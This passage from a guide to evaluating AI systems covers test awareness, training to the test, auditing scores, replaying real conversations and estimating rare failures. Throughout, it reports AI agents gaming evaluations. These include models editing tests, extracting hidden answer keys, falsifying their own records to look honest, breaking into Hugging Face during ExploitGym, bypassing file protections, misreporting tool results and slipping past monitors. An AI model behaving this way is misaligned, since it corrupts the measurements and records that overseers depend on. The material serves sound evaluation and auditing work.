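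Developers could also train models not to mention tests. This remedy takes the least effort but is the worst, since models can still recognise tests without saying so. Hobbhahn worries that every available method might hide awareness rather than reduce it. The results from Heidari and colleagues support this worry, because what the models said was almost unrelated to what the probe found inside them. A developer who cut the rate of remarks about tests from 20% to zero would have little reason to think that recognition had fallen too, and would have lost the easiest way to notice it. A tester who learns that the developer filtered or penalised such remarks should therefore give no weight to a low rate.

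A better aim is for the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, which allow the model to point out that it may be in a test but ask it to act as if the consequences could be real. A developer that succeeded would no longer need to hide its tests. But checking for success requires a version of the test that the model mistakes for real use, so the developer would still need some realistic tests, though perhaps fewer.

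For the coding agent, the tester can replace the assumption in the "no gaming" row of the claim sheet with the two failure rates, the number of tasks and the cues removed from the live-looking version. If the agent mentions testing in some runs, the sheet should also give separate failure rates for runs with and without such remarks. A lower rate in the runs with remarks is a warning sign but doesn't prove that awareness caused it, because the tasks that look most like tests may also be the easiest.

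## Check how the score was earned

A model can behave the same in a test as in real use and still earn a misleading score, if it earned the score in a way the test's author did not intend. The developer may have trained it on the kind of task being measured, the model may have exploited the scorer, or the scorer may be wrong about which answers are correct. A faulty scorer isn't gaming in itself, but it makes gaming more likely. If the scorer rejects every correct answer, for example, a model can pass only by cheating.

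### Training towards the tested task

Keeping test items secret prevents contamination, but a developer who knows what kind of task a test contains can still train on thousands of similar ones. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, argues that this practice, called training to the test task, would remain a problem even if no item ever leaked. Suppose a safety benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions in English. A developer who trains on such questions will get a model that is really better at answering them. New questions of the same kind would expose a model that had only memorised the old ones, but this model will do well on them too. To detect training to the task, the tester needs a different task that depends on the same property, such as open-ended requests in another language.

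Training for a test can be useful. Carmakers protected drivers by strengthening their cars for the small-overlap crash test. But the resulting score is misleading when the tested tasks leave out something that matters.

Truong and colleagues model the problem as a game. An evaluator wants a model θ that does well on every task, weighted by how much each matters to society:

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) f(θ)

Here f(θ) is the model's score on task f, and μ(f) is the probability that people will need that task. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks. If it announces a fixed set, the developer gains nothing by improving the model on other tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that there are always possible unlisted tasks for which this leaves society worse off.

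Their remedy is for the evaluator to keep its tasks private and score the model on one drawn at random. The developer then does best by training for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. The loss to society is at most

4B × TV(μ, developer's belief)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, from 0 to 1. So a developer who expects the evaluator to test everything that matters will build a model that does well on everything that matters, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The weak point is the developer's belief. If the developer guesses correctly that the evaluator has only English tests, secrecy does nothing for other languages.

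A score based on one task is also very noisy. Using k tasks per round reduces the noise, but the developer then sees more of what the evaluator tests each round. If there are N possible tasks and the developer starts with accurate beliefs, the loss after t rounds is at most 4B × kt/(kt + N). Since the loss can never exceed B, this bound guarantees nothing once the evaluator has revealed about N/3 tasks. With 400 possible tasks, that takes seven rounds at 20 tasks a round, or 134 rounds at one task a round.

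The evaluator can counter this by adding tasks where users report failures. In a simulation based on an academic benchmark, the loss peaked and then fell when the evaluator made these corrections, but kept growing when it didn't. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating rarely, and Truong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks operate this way. These results come from theory and simulation, so they don't show how real developers respond to private tests. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check. Still, the company with the coding agent could easily keep some kinds of task private, as well as individual items.

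### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same supporting software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats runs with cheating.

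| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheats as failures assumes it would have failed, and counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded. Dropping them assumes it would have done about as well as it did in the remaining runs. The invented numbers below show how much the choice can matter.

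| | Honest passes | Cheats | Failures | Score if cheats fail | Score if dropped | Score if cheats pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 80 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 84% | 85% |
| Long tasks | 2 | 15 | 3 | 10% | 40% | 85% |

How the tester scores cheating runs hardly affects the result on short tasks, but it moves the score on long tasks from 10% to 85%. If cheating runs count as failures, the model's success rate drops below 50% somewhere between the short tasks and the long ones, so the tester can estimate the time horizon. If they count as successes, the success rate is still 85% on the longest tasks in the test, and any estimate of where it reaches 50% is an extrapolation. Excluding the cheating runs leaves only five runs on long tasks.

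METR had the same difficulties and considers none of its three figures robust. The figure of over 270 hours is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR doesn't trust its tasks. The 71-hour figure has such a wide interval because dropping the cheats left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 11.3-hour figure looks the most reasonable, but it would be too high if METR had missed some cheats, and too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

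METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI, Sol's developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was open, because if OpenAI noticed and reported this behaviour, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But METR says it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating therefore isn't good news unless the tester also knows how much cheating the detector misses.

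### Closing the leak and running the test again

A tester can sometimes remove the shortcut and repeat the task to see how the model does without it. Anthropic did this after Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, the web-research benchmark, and found its answer key. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a better method of detecting cheating flagged 11 answers in a multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the model still got eight right. Its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that five of 11 answers were still correct.

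If a is the share of cheated tasks that the model passes on the second attempt, the corrected score is

(honest passes + a × cheats) / all runs

In the invented long tasks, passing nine of the 15 on the second attempt would give a score of 55%. This estimate is better than any of the three treatments because it replaces an assumption with a measurement. But it is only as reliable as the block on the leaked material, and 11 answers are too few to give a precise value of a.

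Correcting for cheating changed the overall BrowseComp score only slightly. The cheating could still matter, because a model that searches for an answer key may do the same in other work.

### Cheating that spread beyond the test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, an evaluation that scores agents on exploiting known flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to attempts to cheat the scorer. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they could produce correct answers without doing the tasks.

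The agents, however, expected the scorer to also read their records to see how they got each answer. So they looked for ways to make cheating look like honest work, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part. METR concludes that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up the check they expected, so a simple cheat would have passed.

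Expecting a check therefore didn't stop the agents from cheating, and it led them to work on falsifying their own records. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some falsified material, all of it on a small scale, so an auditor who relies on records that an agent can alter may be misled. METR's findings are also limited, because it had about 1,300 very long records and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, which it describes as often unreliable.

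### How often models cheat

To measure how readily models cheat, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives them coding tasks they cannot pass honestly. The researchers took tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model change the tests that check the code. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result, such as a function returning 5 when the task description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both the right and the wrong result. The researchers told the models to follow the description if it disagreed with the tests, and not to edit the tests, so any pass broke the instructions.

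For the tasks from SWE-bench, which are based on real software projects, they also checked that both the original correct solution and an empty one failed the changed tests. This left 349 tasks in each version. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 49% and 50% of the conflicting tasks. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it. On shorter programming puzzles, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

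Small changes to the set-up had large effects:

- **Instructions.** On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with instructions to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the stricter wording reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%.
- **A way out.** When models could end a task by asking for a person to step in, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
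- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests without editing them avoided that cost, but some cheats still worked.

A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, so testers should measure it with the instructions and permissions that the product will use. Zhong and colleagues also report that more capable models generally cheated more, but the evidence is weak because it covers only eight models. Yet within the Claude family, newer and more capable models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

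These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested seven newer agents, this time on tasks where cheating was optional. The agents had to build models that predict a number or a category from a table of data, and to get the best possible score on a public test set. In one task, each record belonged to an entity, such as a device, and its target value was

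y = learnable signal + entity offset + noise

A predictor can legitimately learn the signal from the other columns. But the same entities appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could also look up an entity's earlier values and recover the offset. This shortcut raises the public score but doesn't help with new entities. Prasad and colleagues kept a hidden test set containing only new entities, so a large gap between the public and hidden scores was strong evidence that an agent had used the shortcut.

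Two AI judges read the records, compared the scores and classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often did no logged work, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A third judge, from a model family that was not being tested, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. The rate was much lower, at 16.3%, in one kind of task where the labels were random and no honest method could do better than 50% except by luck.

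Some of this behaviour may not be cheating. In half the runs, the agents were told only to improve the public score, and a person with the same instructions might have used the shortcut too. But in the other half, the agents were warned against such shortcuts, and the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the warning than without it. In most of the runs that both judges called reward hacking, the agents also showed some awareness of the problem, so misunderstood instructions are unlikely to be the main explanation.

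It is unclear why a warning had so little effect here when stricter instructions had worked so well for GPT-5 on the puzzles. This may be because Zhong and colleagues gave the model the alternative of stopping and reporting the problem, while the warning only prohibited certain actions. The models and tasks also differed, so this is a guess.

### When the scorer is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from real software projects, each with tests that check a model's fix. OpenAI released it in 2024 after experts had removed many flawed problems from an earlier version. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

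- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected fixes that worked. One required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest score a model could earn honestly would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains would have been weak evidence of better coding ability.

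Some models passed such problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled in its written reasoning the software's release notes, which included a detail that the tests required but the description omitted. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The broken problems accidentally worked like ImpossibleBench, except that passing them showed memory of the material rather than a willingness to break rules.

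OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

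A scorer that rejects correct work makes a model look weaker than it is. This is a nuisance for a buyer, but in a test of dangerous capability it gives false reassurance. OpenAI uses capability measurements in its safety decisions and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case. Its method is to audit problems that a model often fails. This will rarely reveal the opposite fault, a scorer that accepts bad work, so an auditor should examine passes as well as failures.

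### Auditing the coding agent's score

Suppose the company wants to check how its coding agent earned its result of three violations in 600 tasks. The tester should first check the scorer by deliberately changing files outside the agent's folder in several ways and seeing whether the comparison of files before and after catches each change. The tester should also run known correct solutions to a sample of tasks to find any that are impossible by accident.

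The next step is to read full records, including those of runs that passed. If a tester reads 60 randomly chosen clean runs and finds no hidden problem, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 5%, well above the 1.5% in the company's claim. An AI monitor can read every record, but the tester has to know how many cheats it misses. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted a model's excuse that its code had to stay compatible with older software.

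Testers can check how many cheats the monitor catches by including tasks that the agent cannot pass honestly, since every pass is almost certainly a cheat. For example, a task might require changing a file that the agent has no permission to touch, in which case the agent should stop and tell the user. The tester should run these tasks in an isolated copy of the environment, with a time limit and someone watching, because impossible tasks led the agents in the Hugging Face incident to start looking for cheats. If the product gives the agent a way to ask for help, the test should too.

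Now suppose the tester finds 12 runs in which the agent interfered with the file comparison, so nobody knows whether it strayed outside its folder. The violation rate is 0.5% if these runs count as clean or are dropped, and 2.5% if they count as violations. The limit is 1.5%, so the claim holds only if they don't count as violations. The tester should report the whole range, then protect the comparison and run those 12 tasks again. Even if the agent stays in its folder in every repeated run, the tester should record the interference on the claim sheet as a finding about the agent's disposition.

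When a rerun isn't possible, the cautious treatment depends on the claim:

| Claim | Cautious way to count a cheating run |
|---|---|
| The agent can do useful work | Failure |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Success |
| The agent respects its limits | Violation |

These checks depend on records the agent could not have changed. The company should store these records outside the sandbox and compare a sample with logs kept by other systems, such as the network or file server.

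## Draw test cases from real use

When testers write their own cases, they have to guess what people will ask for, and the model can often detect that it is being tested. Taking cases from real use reduces both problems. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for this called deployment simulation. Testers take conversations that people had with an older model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write another. They use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

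Sampling real conversations gives a test nearly the same mix of situations as real use, so the mix term in the earlier formula for the gap between test and use almost disappears. The behaviour term remains, because the model may reply differently in a replay than it does to real people. But a developer can check a forecast against real use after release, which is rarely possible with a pass mark.

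### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from the older model's recent traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
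4. Add anything worth tracking to the list, and fix a grader for each item. The graders here are prompts that tell another language model what to look for. Their counts are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X replying to prefixes from model Y's traffic. The forecast for a category of misbehaviour c is then

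r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y)

The left side is the real rate once people use X, and the right side is the simulated rate. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would react to that reply. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

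The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It covered only the "Thinking" versions of these models. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, its programming interface, its coding product and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

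### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts, and the tests they would apply, before looking at the real rates. They updated the forecasts after the model's release because they had improved the simulation, but they still had not seen the outcomes. They analysed the earlier releases retrospectively.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI evaluation made of real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that every rate would be the same as for the previous model.

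The simulation did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three changes of model and nine kinds of disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7. However, three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model had failed its extremism prompts. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, a much less certain advantage. In the 14 cases where the rate changed by less, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, about the same as chance.

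OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 for its forecasts, where the error factor is the larger of the forecast and the real rate divided by the smaller. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 6.7 or 15. The correlation between forecasts and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the categories range from about one case per 100,000 replies to over 300, and any method that separated the common categories from the rare ones would also produce a high correlation.

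The main registered test asked whether the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change. It scored each forecast by

NLL = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked and K is the number that misbehaved. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The test therefore gave no support to the claim that simulating a release is more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. The table shows some of the hits and misses, as rates per 100,000 replies.

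| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error factor of forecast | Error factor of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
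| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

In the first row, the rate of misreported tool results tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A developer would want this kind of warning before release.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error factor in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it selects the categories where "no change" was wrong. Before release, a developer can't identify those categories and can only see where the forecast differs from the old rate. By the paper's figures, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 8 categories for GPT-5.4. The real rate moved in the forecast direction in 5 of them, and in the other 3 the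 simulation forecast a fall but the rate rose. A forecast fall is therefore weak grounds for relaxing a safeguard, though a forecast rise is a good reason to investigate.

The simulation did better against the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, with a lower score in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

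### The calculator error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do a calculation but behaves as though it had searched the web. OpenAI first saw this in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Chance can't explain the difference, since 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and three or four at the predicted rate.

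The error could come from the replay environment or from a change in what people were asking. To separate these, the researchers ran 5.4 → 5.4, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own traffic. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

In the first bracket, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so a difference suggests that the replay environment has an effect. In the second, only the conversations differ. The two errors can partly cancel if they go in opposite directions.

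With a perfect replay environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. Even on its own traffic, GPT-5.4 did this at most an eighth as often in the replay as with real users. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. They find this encouraging because software is easier to fix than a change in what people ask. That seems right, but the forecasts they scored all predate the fix.

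A tester can look for this kind of error before release by replaying the old model, whose real rates are already known. The simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, but the real one was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54, which is closer to the real 63.4. But the same correction for non-violent crime lowers the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, which is further from the real 11.4. The comparison is therefore better for finding unreliable categories than for correcting their forecasts.

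Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit in step 3 works. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed the behaviour before the model's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new form of misalignment they knew of in this traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit finds less common problems.

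### Whether the model notices the replay

To see whether replays look like tests, the researchers asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify conversations the model had written. They also searched the reasoning in each conversation for metagaming and remarks about being tested.

| | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
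| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.84–76% |

Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It identified conventional tests largely by obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing conversations that contain its own replies (5.2 → 5.2). In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that contain another model's replies, which may affect how test-like the conversations seem. Li and colleagues tested this by having models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in conversations from six different models. The original model's identity still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed, and rewriting more messages didn't steadily reduce it. Successive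 OpenAI models probably write more alike than models from different companies, so the problem may be smaller for OpenAI than for a company that switches suppliers and replays its old logs.

### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying a chat requires only the text, but an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original run. Rebuilding them as they were is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

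Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, write the responses that the agent's tools would have given. They started from about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn, which can involve many tool calls. The simulator could draw on four sources:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any temporary failure
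- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

A separate model then saw a real and a simulated version of each turn and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time with no extra sources and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model was capable of the task, since it had picked correctly 88% of the time when the simulations used no extra sources.

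When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. These results are encouraging, but simulating a tool response realistically is a weaker achievement than forecasting a model's behaviour accurately, and the study checked its forecasts against later use only for chat. The original session also helps less when the new model takes a very different path, as a more capable or persistent model is likely to do. The behaviour of such models is also the hardest to predict.

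### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only developers have the private traffic. To test whether outsiders could use public data instead, the researchers repeated the chat study with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers had each of three GPT-5 models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 conversations. The mean error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Estimates from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

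*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives more detail from a slightly larger set of models. WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its real one. But in six categories related to agent work, such as lying about tools, raw error factors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

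Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error factor for misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, although errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An auditor with public data can therefore learn roughly which chat failures are common, but should not use WildChat to predict how an agent will behave.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had published scores from the automated audit Petri, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also matters in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures, such as being too compliant. They acknowledge that an OpenAI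 judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same order, but this does little to remove the concern because o3 is also from OpenAI.

### Work by other groups

So far, only OpenAI has compared forecasts with real rates, and it has both the traffic needed to do so and an interest in the result. Other groups have tested how realistic replayed sessions are, or used them to look for particular kinds of misbehaviour.

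Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off 100 public coding sessions partway through. An auditor model then played both the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges, steering towards a chosen situation, such as one where the agent's password fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file. A judge comparing the results with other real sessions picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the untouched originals and 29% for audits invented from scratch. The comparison used only ten source sessions, and the judge saw the real opening along with the invented ending, which may have hidden flaws in the ending.

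Misbehaviour appeared in 1% to 94% of these audits, depending on the situation and the model. These rates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but they don't predict how often models will misbehave in real work, because the auditor created the temptation and nobody knows how often it arises there. For example, Kimi K3 kept bypassing file protections after a written rule forbade it, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely. Lim and Neo report that Anthropic does something similar, starting some audits of Claude Mythos 5 from selected internal coding sessions.

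Starting from a real opening message doesn't seem to be enough to make a simulated session realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) took the first user message from each of 50 real sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and simulated everything after it. They then asked each tested model whether the simulated or the original session was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the simulation less than 20% of the time, even with the best single method. The task was easier for OpenAI's simulator, which replaced only the last turn and had access to the original.

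Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that making audits more realistic can raise or lower measured misbehaviour. In their wider set of audits, it rose for three models, partly because the models complied with harmful requests hidden in routine work after refusing blunt ones. It fell for GPT-5.5, whose worst behaviour had been taking drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, when no human was available. The more realistic audits rarely created that situation. Ahlqvist and colleagues also describe Gram, an auditing system for Google's Gemini agents, where more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero.

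### What old conversations leave out

A replay can test only what people asked the previous model. They may not have asked it for things it couldn't do, and its logs contain no cases involving tools or permissions it didn't have. If a company gives its agent access to email for the first time, old traffic won't show how the agent will use it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

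Traffic also changes while the model stays the same. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones might have been better.

A forecast can match the outcome even when the graders are wrong, because the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses half of all cases, the forecast and the measured rate may both be 10 per 100,000 when the true rate is 20. Several of the graders also read the model's reasoning to detect deception, so they would miss more of it if later models reasoned less openly. The graders therefore need the same audit as any other scorer.

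The number of conversations also limits how rare a behaviour the tests can measure. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures need other methods.

### Replaying the coding agent's tasks

The company with the coding agent has an advantage over an outside auditor, because it owns the logs and can restore each repository to its state at the time of the session. Suppose it wants to replace build 4.1 with build 4.2. The tester draws 3,000 of last month's sessions at random, cuts each one at a random user message, and restores the files in an isolated container. Most commands can then run for real, and only the outside services need simulating.

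The tester should replay build 4.1 first. If its logs show that it left its folder in 0.5% of sessions, it should do so in about 15 of the 3,000 replays. If it does so in only three, the container probably lacks something that the real sessions had, such as a shared folder. Until the tester finds what is missing, a low rate for build 4.2 would be weak evidence that it stays in its folder.

Real sessions may contain passwords and personal details, which the tester has to remove. Realistic but useless substitutes are safer than obvious placeholders, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. In the audits by Lim and Neo, Kimi K3 wrote that an invented identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

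The tester then replays last month's sessions on build 4.2, writes down the forecast for each kind of misbehaviour, and freezes the graders. A month after the switch, the same graders check the new logs. If the forecasts were usually within a factor of two but once wrong by a factor of ten, the company should record both figures on the claim sheet, beside the next forecast. If build 4.2 has a tool that build 4.1 lacked, the tester has to write test cases for it by hand, because last month's sessions contain none.

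## Search for rare and unforeseen failures

If build 4.2 gets through all 3,000 replayed sessions without leaving its folder, it may still leave it once in every 1,000. When a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about

p = 3/n

If the failure rate were above this bound, n trials would all pass less than 5% of the time. The bound holds only for the mix of cases the tester sampled.

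A test of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once requires about 30 million conversations. Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than finding one example. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it takes 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million.

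Evaluators also have to find the failures among the results. If 30 million conversations contain perhaps three real failures, a grader that wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 would also raise about 3,000 false alarms.

### Oversampling risky cases

A tester who suspects which cases will fail can use importance sampling, which means testing those cases more often than they occur in real use and then correcting the estimate. The tester weights each failure by the share of such cases in real use divided by their share in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of test runs.

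Suppose 1% of the coding agent's tasks touch a shared folder, and the tester uses 500 of 1,000 runs on those tasks. The results here are invented.

| | Share in use | Runs | Weight of a failure | Failures | Adds to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-folder tasks | 1% | 500 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Other tasks | 99% | 500 | 1.98 | 0 | 0 |

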